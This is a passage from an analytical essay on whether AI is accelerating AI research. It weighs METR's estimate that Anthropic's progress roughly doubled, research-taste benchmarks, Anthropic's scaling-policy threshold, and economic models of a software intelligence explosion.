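Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper to read. This casts some doubt on the idea that AI has mastered the engineering and lacks only taste. An agent can write code that runs without errors and still fail to find the settings and small adjustments that make a method work. The test covered only one technique, though, and the agents might have done better with another.

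### Is research taste improving?

Anthropic's third test looked at smaller decisions, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

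Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so winning 64% of them doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researcher. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's decision was already good, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a fraction *x* of all decisions resemble the poor ones and the rest resemble the good ones. A model would then win

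0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*)

of the time. For this to exceed one half, more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be like the ones Anthropic picked for being poor. That seems unlikely, but the model could still be very useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to take its advice.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of a trend because the models faced the same decisions. But there were only 129 decisions, and the judge was another Claude model, so the evidence is far from conclusive.

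*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement about larger questions. Researchers rated AI-written proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which at least one researcher had a strong preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

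The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's lead over guessing is uncertain. Models also score points for agreeing with people rather than for being right. If experienced researchers share a mistaken belief about which projects are promising, a model with better taste than theirs would lose points. Baig and colleagues had good reason to accept this limitation, since they would have had to carry out the proposals to find out which were better. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. Choosing between such proposals is closer to the choice a research director faces.

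The most recent evidence comes from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which presents new results on public models, including on tasks that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

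AI is superhuman at some AI research tasks, especially making code faster and searching for methods that improve a well-designed score on small models. It is already useful for engineering and for running experiments, though less reliable when results are noisy. It is not yet superhuman at inventing techniques, deciding whether the evidence is good enough, or choosing which project to pursue. Its research taste is probably improving, but the main evidence for a trend is one small test by Anthropic. The other tests are too new to show how quickly AI is catching up with human researchers, and several used models that newer ones have since replaced.

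The failure to design useful evaluations matters most for the direct version of link three. If AI could both invent good measures of progress and improve the scores, it could take over much of the work that Wu thinks Patel has left to people. METR's result suggests that people still had to do that work as of November.

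## How much has AI sped up AI progress so far?

If AI already does much of the engineering in AI research, the companies that use it most should be improving their models faster than they used to. The best evidence of such a speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before on *well-specified tasks*, those with clear instructions and a clear standard of success.

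### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, contributing the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees, reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and saw forecasts of a future model's performance. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

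The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index designed by Epoch AI. An index of this kind gives each model a single level of capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. It assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one two points below should score 12%. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, and to keep measuring progress after models reach 100% on the easier benchmarks.

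METR estimates that AECI scores at Anthropic have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

### What "twice as fast" means

At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The interval runs from 18 to 34 months' worth. The faster rate doesn't mean the models are twice as good as they were a year ago, or that progress is still getting faster. If the pace stayed at double the old rate, progress that would have taken ten years would take five.

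Patel expects automated research to make about six years' progress in one year. Research that stayed at twice the usual pace would take about three years to do that, so the pace would have to triple again to meet his forecast.

Measuring the speed of AI progress at all is also problematic. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. If the best models of three successive years score 100, 110 and 130 on some index, the second gain is twice the first, so the speed of progress seems to have doubled. But if someone redesigned the index so that the third model scored 120, it would still rank the models in the same order, and the two gains would be equal. Restating the result as years of past progress doesn't help, because the number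 of years depends on the same scale.

AECI is less arbitrary than my example suggests, because its formula ties each point to a fixed change in the odds of success on a benchmark. But nobody knows whether equal changes in those odds reflect equal changes in ability. The doubling is best read as a claim about benchmark performance under one sensible way of combining scores.

### Why the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9

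The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. When METR made other analytical choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The high end means that Anthropic's pace has almost tripled, while the low end is a very small speedup, since the past year's progress would have taken about 13 months at the old rate.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record may be the better guide. It's also possible that Anthropic has sped up more than other companies. That would matter a great deal for the hypothesis, because 1.9 would then reflect an unusually good year at one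 company.

Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could argue this. Adding the most recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In August, Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. People outside the company may therefore notice an acceleration late.

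Overall, METR thinks the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes me somewhat more inclined to believe the result, since people who misread ambiguous data usually do so in favour of what they already expected.

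### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the effects of the causes simply add together, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But it also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025, so AI seems to have become the main cause only later.

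Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, compared with a single straight trend beginning in 2023. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, and two straight lines fitted the data best. We would expect this pattern if a new training method had raised the rate of progress once, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it.

Reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further doubling after October 2025. Another new method could, and Anthropic's staff might have found it with or without much help from AI. To rule that out, an outsider would need to know which methods improved the models and who or what came up with them, which an AI company is unlikely to publish.

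Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and explain which findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

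The redactions aren't suspicious in themselves, because if AI's help is as valuable as METR thinks, a description of how Anthropic gets so much of it would be very useful to a competitor. But they mean everyone else has to trust METR's judgement on the most important question. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might therefore disagree about as much as they do now even if they saw the full report.

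### Has general ability risen as quickly?

Link four requires AI research to raise general ability, but METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. A company that became twice as good at training models for such tasks could progress twice as fast on an index of those tasks without its models' judgement improving any faster than before.

Test results can overstate how useful a model's work is. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark based on real projects. But this doesn't necessarily undermine an estimate of the speed of progress. Suppose the share of tasks a model passes rises from 40% to 80%, and maintainers would accept half of the passing work both times. The usable share then also doubles, from 20% to 40%. The estimate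 is wrong only if the fraction of passing work that is usable has changed.

Naam's data suggest that the gap may have widened, at least at OpenAI, where AI's performance on everyday research tasks fell further behind benchmark trends between June and October. The data cover four months at a different company, but they measure messier work and point in the opposite direction from the index.

The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the benchmark's games test whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. But we can't use the scores to tell whether learning sped up after October 2025, because the benchmark only appeared in March 2026. METR has also had trouble measuring recent progress. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

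Revenue is a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, since customers will pay for useful work whether or not a program can score it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8 times.

Todd explains why this apparent acceleration may not be real. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5 times a year while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.75 times in the first year. By then the faster company has 74% of the total, so combined revenue grows 8.3 times in the second year even though neither company's growth has sped up. Many customers are also paying for programming,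 where AI's results are easiest to check.

A more convincing test would be to give models from each of the past three years tasks that need judgement, and have experts grade the work without knowing which model did it. If the yearly improvement had doubled since October 2025, that would be good evidence that general ability was rising faster too. METR's report supports the claim that AI research has sped up progress on checkable tasks, but it doesn't show how general that progress is.

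### Code written and research led by AI

AI companies publish much larger numbers than METR's, but these mostly describe how much work AI does. Leodex's *Anthropic warns AI agents could soon improve themselves without human intervention* reported that in June 2026 Claude wrote roughly 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing Anthropic made in October.

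The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. If an engineer spends all day explaining a program to Claude and correcting what comes back, Claude has still written 100% of it.

The quantity of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree.

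The Cobb–Douglas formula from Cotra's extrapolation shows how such an argument can work. Let *w* be the weight of coding in a researcher's work, with everything else having the weight 1 − *w*. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

8^*w*.

| Weight of coding | Gain in research from eight times the code |
| --- | --- |
| One half | 2.8 times |
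| One third | 2.0 times |
| One quarter | 1.7 times |

Kwa also has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as code written before 2025. If half of the new code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold, and the first row of the table would fall to 2.0.

Writing more useful code doesn't necessarily lead to more good ideas either. A commenter on Kwa's note said that AI lets them test product ideas faster, but they find good ones about as often as before. Suppose a team used to test its 20 most promising ideas each year, of which one worked, and can now test 160 with AI. If the 140 extra ideas are less promising and only 1% of them work, the team can expect about 2.4 successes a year, so eight times as many experiments would produce 2.4 times as much progress.

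Anthropic's latest figures clearly show the difference between output and progress. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The baseline differs slightly from the one used for the earlier figure of eight, but the increase within a few months was evidently enormous. No estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving has risen nearly as much.

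Anthropic's figure for research is more relevant here. In September, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Narayanan warned readers not to mistake the chart of these estimates for a sign of an explosion. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the chart, and people still supervised the work. The company probably handed over the easiest work first, so the next 25% may take longer.

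OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the company's total research labour would be 4.1 times what its staff supply. Under Cotra's square-root rule, its methods would then improve about twice as fast. If methods and training compute had previously contributed equally to progress, overall progress would be about 50% faster. These assumptions are generous, because agents are cheap enough to use for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Even so, the resulting speedup is smaller than the one METR found at Anthropic.

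### Why staff can't simply say how much AI helps

Another approach is to ask the researchers. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users of the company's AI reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of over 3x. A few people must have reported very large gains to pull the mean that far above the median. More recently, Anthropic staff have informally estimated a speedup of about 12x.

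Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey to argue that the company's models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answers were not fine-grained enough, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

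METR's best-known reason for distrusting such surveys is a randomised trial from early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

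This result applies to the tools of early 2025, though critics of AI still cite it. In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks, starting in August 2025.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
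| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The two new estimates suggest that AI was now saving time, though both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

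A study that leaves out even a few tasks can miss a real speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together they take 110 hours by hand and 92 with AI, a saving of 16%. If the developer leaves out the last task, the study finds no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. One person never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR now considers the data unreliable for measuring how much AI helps, and has been looking at other designs, such as running shorter, better-paid experiments or giving everyone the same tasks.

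The first trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time, though none of this evidence shows that AI slows anyone down in late 2026. A researcher who reports a twelvefold speedup is judging how large the speedup is, which is harder, and nobody at Anthropic can easily remember what a comparable week without AI was like.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The question of whether progress has doubled has practical consequences because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" with two conditions:

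1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

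METR was right about this. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and METR's own interval a few months later ran from 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is supposed to give an early warning.

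At the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

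Cotra and Anthropic therefore agree that the company has crossed the line, but Cotra relies on METR's estimate of the past year, while Anthropic relies largely on what it expects to happen next. The policy allows either basis. Anthropic knows far more than anyone else about the models it is about to train, so its private forecast deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check that forecast against a record of past results.

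## Would the gains compound?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace might keep rising or settle at the new level. Better AI gives researchers more help, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Economists have a simple model of how these two effects combine.

### How the loop works

The research organisation Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in March 2025. The paper introduces the model with a toy example. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, enough to run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers halve the computation an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two.

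If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AI researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers the company can then run need 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the number of papers needed instead rises from two to three and then to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

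The general version needs two quantities. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

d*S*/d*t* = *R*^*a* · *S*^(1 − *b*).

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace, but economists usually assume a lower value because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's research. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called this kind of slowdown the "complexity brake", as Interconnects recounts.

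Now let AI do all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The equation becomes

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 + *a* − *b*),

and each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the last. Growth speeds up only if *a* is greater than *b*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*b* exceeds 1.

| *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* | Each doubling, compared with the last |
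| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 13% shorter |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 41% longer |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Twice as long |

A value of 1.2 for *a* is generous, since it means that doubling the effort more than doubles the pace. With more ordinary values, the same ratio still produces acceleration, but less of it.

The ratio *a*/*b* is the returns to research. When growth is steady, *R*^*a* and *S*^*b* rise at the same rate, so software doubles *a*/*b* times for every doubling of effort. Notation varies in this literature. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses λ and β for *a* and *b*, and *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *a* − *b*, while Forethought uses *r* for the ratio *a*/*b*. Growth speeds up when *r* is above 1 on either definition.

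Ord points out that when *S* measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also do research that makes it more intelligent. But an explosion in this model need not produce general intelligence, since copying a narrow AI a million times doesn't make it less narrow.

### Forethought's estimate of the returns

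Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate *a*/*b* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. For example, the median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large datasets, while the number of American programmers grew by about 7%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 4. Epoch AI has made more careful estimates for particular fields, and Forethought has collected those estimates.

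| Field | Estimated returns to research |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, in its use of data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. It then raises the estimate to allow for techniques that developers apply after the main training and for new abilities that a measure of efficiency misses, each of which might double the returns. Its best guess for the returns is between 1 and 4, which would usually mean an explosion.

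All these figures come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Some of the progress may have come from the additional chips, or from easy ideas that only became available at each new scale. Forethought therefore lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed. The threshold is near the middle of that range, so the estimate supports taking an explosion seriously but does not show that one is likely.

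The underlying data are also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains some of the problems. Measuring effort by counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and counting only the staff of AI companies misses research done elsewhere. Measures of software progress often assume a constant rate of improvement, so they can't show whether progress has recently sped up.

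Returns below 1 would still allow a period of very fast progress. Suppose *a* equals 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes 32 times as good in about ten months. With returns of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than three months, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the growth.

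One such limit is the time it takes to train a new model, which can be months. Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a company could finish the next training run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computation into it. The company would give up some capability for the extra speed. Ord's argument about generation times implies that it can't keep shortening the loop forever, but it could go through many improvements before the loop stopped getting shorter.

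### When research needs chips as well as researchers

The shortage of chips for experiments is a more serious obstacle. An AI company can test only as many ideas as its chips allow, so if it had ten times as many researchers and no more chips, many of them would be waiting for results.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour *L* and experiment compute *K* have equal weight, a standard formula for research effort is

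*R* = (½*L*^*p* + ½*K*^*p*)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *L* × *K*, the Cobb–Douglas rule that Cotra used. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
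| 2 | 1.5 times | 4.3 times | 30 times |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more computation per employee, that suggests they could easily replace one with the other. Their estimate was 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

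Whitfill and Wu then tried another model, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. As the largest AI models grow, each experiment becomes more expensive, even though computation is getting cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless they can run more experiments.

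The 27 yearly observations therefore fit opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. They also rest on a lot of guesswork. For every company and year, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computation as training. Using the wrong fraction would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but it may well have changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote this later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

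Other estimates from 2026 are closer to assumptions than to measurements. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rule that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, close to Cotra's equal weights.

The value of σ makes a big difference to whether AI research could run away on a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still that *a*/*b* exceeds 1.
- If σ is exactly 1 and labour has half the weight, *a*/*b* has to exceed 2.
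- If σ is below 1, growth can only keep speeding up if *b* is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Giving labour half the weight has the same effect as halving the returns. That would turn Forethought's range of 1 to 4 into 0.5 to 2, which is the same range Forethought reached by judgement.

Forethought suggests several ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts or stop it once the result is clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties using models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

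Whether this is enough depends mostly on how small an experiment can be. Suppose a new method halves the cost of training. If researchers can keep running experiments of the old size, they can run twice as many. But if the company uses the method to train a better model, and its experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, it can only run as many as before. Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that experiments have to grow this way. Davidson's mixture-of-experts example shows that small experiments can mislead, but nobody knows how often the important ones mislead.

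Some methods may also be useful only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, improving *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving it further has no effect unless *T* also increases.

METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic in the near term. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights and fixed compute, the company's methods could have improved at most twice as fast as before, the bottom of Cotra's range. But Anthropic was still adding chips, so this is only weak evidence against a σ that low.

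Companies will probably keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also brings in revenue that can pay for more chips. If chips limit the speed of research, that limit will rise as companies buy more of them. That could sustain rapid progress, but not the software-only singularity that Erdil doubts.

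### The limit set by everything else

Research tasks that AI does not speed up also limit the overall gain. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original, so the research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the remaining 20% would limit the overall speedup to five times.

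If AI makes the same tasks ten times faster again, the total speedup rises only from 3.6 to 4.8. If instead AI helps with 95% of the work and still makes it ten times as fast, the speedup is 6.9. So for the gains to compound, each generation of AI has to take on new kinds of work as well as get faster at the old ones.

AI's gains on a few parts of the work could look like an explosion for a while. Cunningham and colleagues call these periods *growth spurts*. For example, AI is very good at speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. But a program that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Progress then depends on parts of the system, such as the network's design, where testing an idea takes more resources.

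Thomas Kwa's July 2026 analysis of Anthropic's code offers some evidence about how strict this kind of limit is. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every extra piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning experiments. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double their other work, and therefore their code. Yet code per person had risen eightfold, so either the limit isn't that strict or much of the new code isn't contributing to research.

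Kwa's main finding is that, if the extra code is as useful as the old, researchers' overall speedup hardly depends on how easily coding can replace other work. Suppose coding is hard to substitute for other work. Researchers will then use AI to finish their coding quickly and spend most of the day on other things, so AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce eight times as much code. If coding is easy to substitute, they will do more of it, and a smaller speedup in coding is enough. Working through Kwa's model gives these figures, where σ now refers to coding and other work:

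| σ | Speedup in coding per hour | Time now spent coding | Researchers' overall speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

Anthropic could narrow this down considerably by reporting how its researchers spend their time.

Padded code would lower these figures. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the overall speedup falls to about 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

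This is a speedup in people's work, not in AI progress. Under Greenblatt's weights, 2.8 times the labour with no added compute would make research about 1.8 times as productive.

### Is the present loop strong enough?

Naam's claim that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself comes with a chart that credits the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three quantities:

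1. how much software improves for each increase in research effort (the returns);
2. how much more capable AI becomes for each improvement in software;
3. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.

If the product is above 1, the loop can keep speeding up without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume returns of 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

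They then compare this with what happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence that AI sped up engineers at all was inconclusive. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that was accurate and applied to all research effort, the gain would be about 9% a point, well below 15%.

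On those figures, the loop's strength is 0.56, so it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger. But Cunningham and colleagues think that staff exaggerated, and labour is only part of research effort. A lower figure for the rise in total effort is enough to reach Naam's result:

| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would need to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
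| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 1.8 times | 0.24 | 4.2 times |
| 1.5 times | 0.16 | 6.1 times |
| 1.3 times | 0.11 | 9.4 times |

After allowing for compute, Kwa's eightfold increase in code corresponds roughly to the second row. Naam's range corresponds to effort rising by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6. That is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own speedup at only 1.4 to 2 times, before any allowance for compute.

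Forethought's estimate is much more favourable than Naam's mainly because it assumes that AI already does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Naam's figure describes a loop in which people still do much of the work. Both could be right. If the returns are 1 and the present loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, full automation under Forethought's assumptions would raise that strength to 1, which is the 5- to 10-fold increase that Naam says is missing.

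Naam's calculation is therefore good evidence that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. It is much weaker evidence for his larger claim that even fully autonomous self-improvement would probably not lead to runaway progress. That claim depends more on the returns and on the supply of chips for experiments.

The returns are so uncertain that even the present loop might be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. With tenfold growth and effort still tripling, the returns would be about 2.1, and the loop in the top row of the table would already be above the threshold, at 1.2. The returns could also be lower than estimated if effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research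 compute used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors describe their calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times that spring, so most of the gain came near the end. Staff have since informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, three times the figure from April. Under Greenblatt's weights, if the speedup really tripled, that would push the loop past the threshold as long as the index rose by less than about four points over the same period. These reports are too informal to establish that the loop has passed the threshold, but they are a good reason not to treat Naam's figure as permanent.

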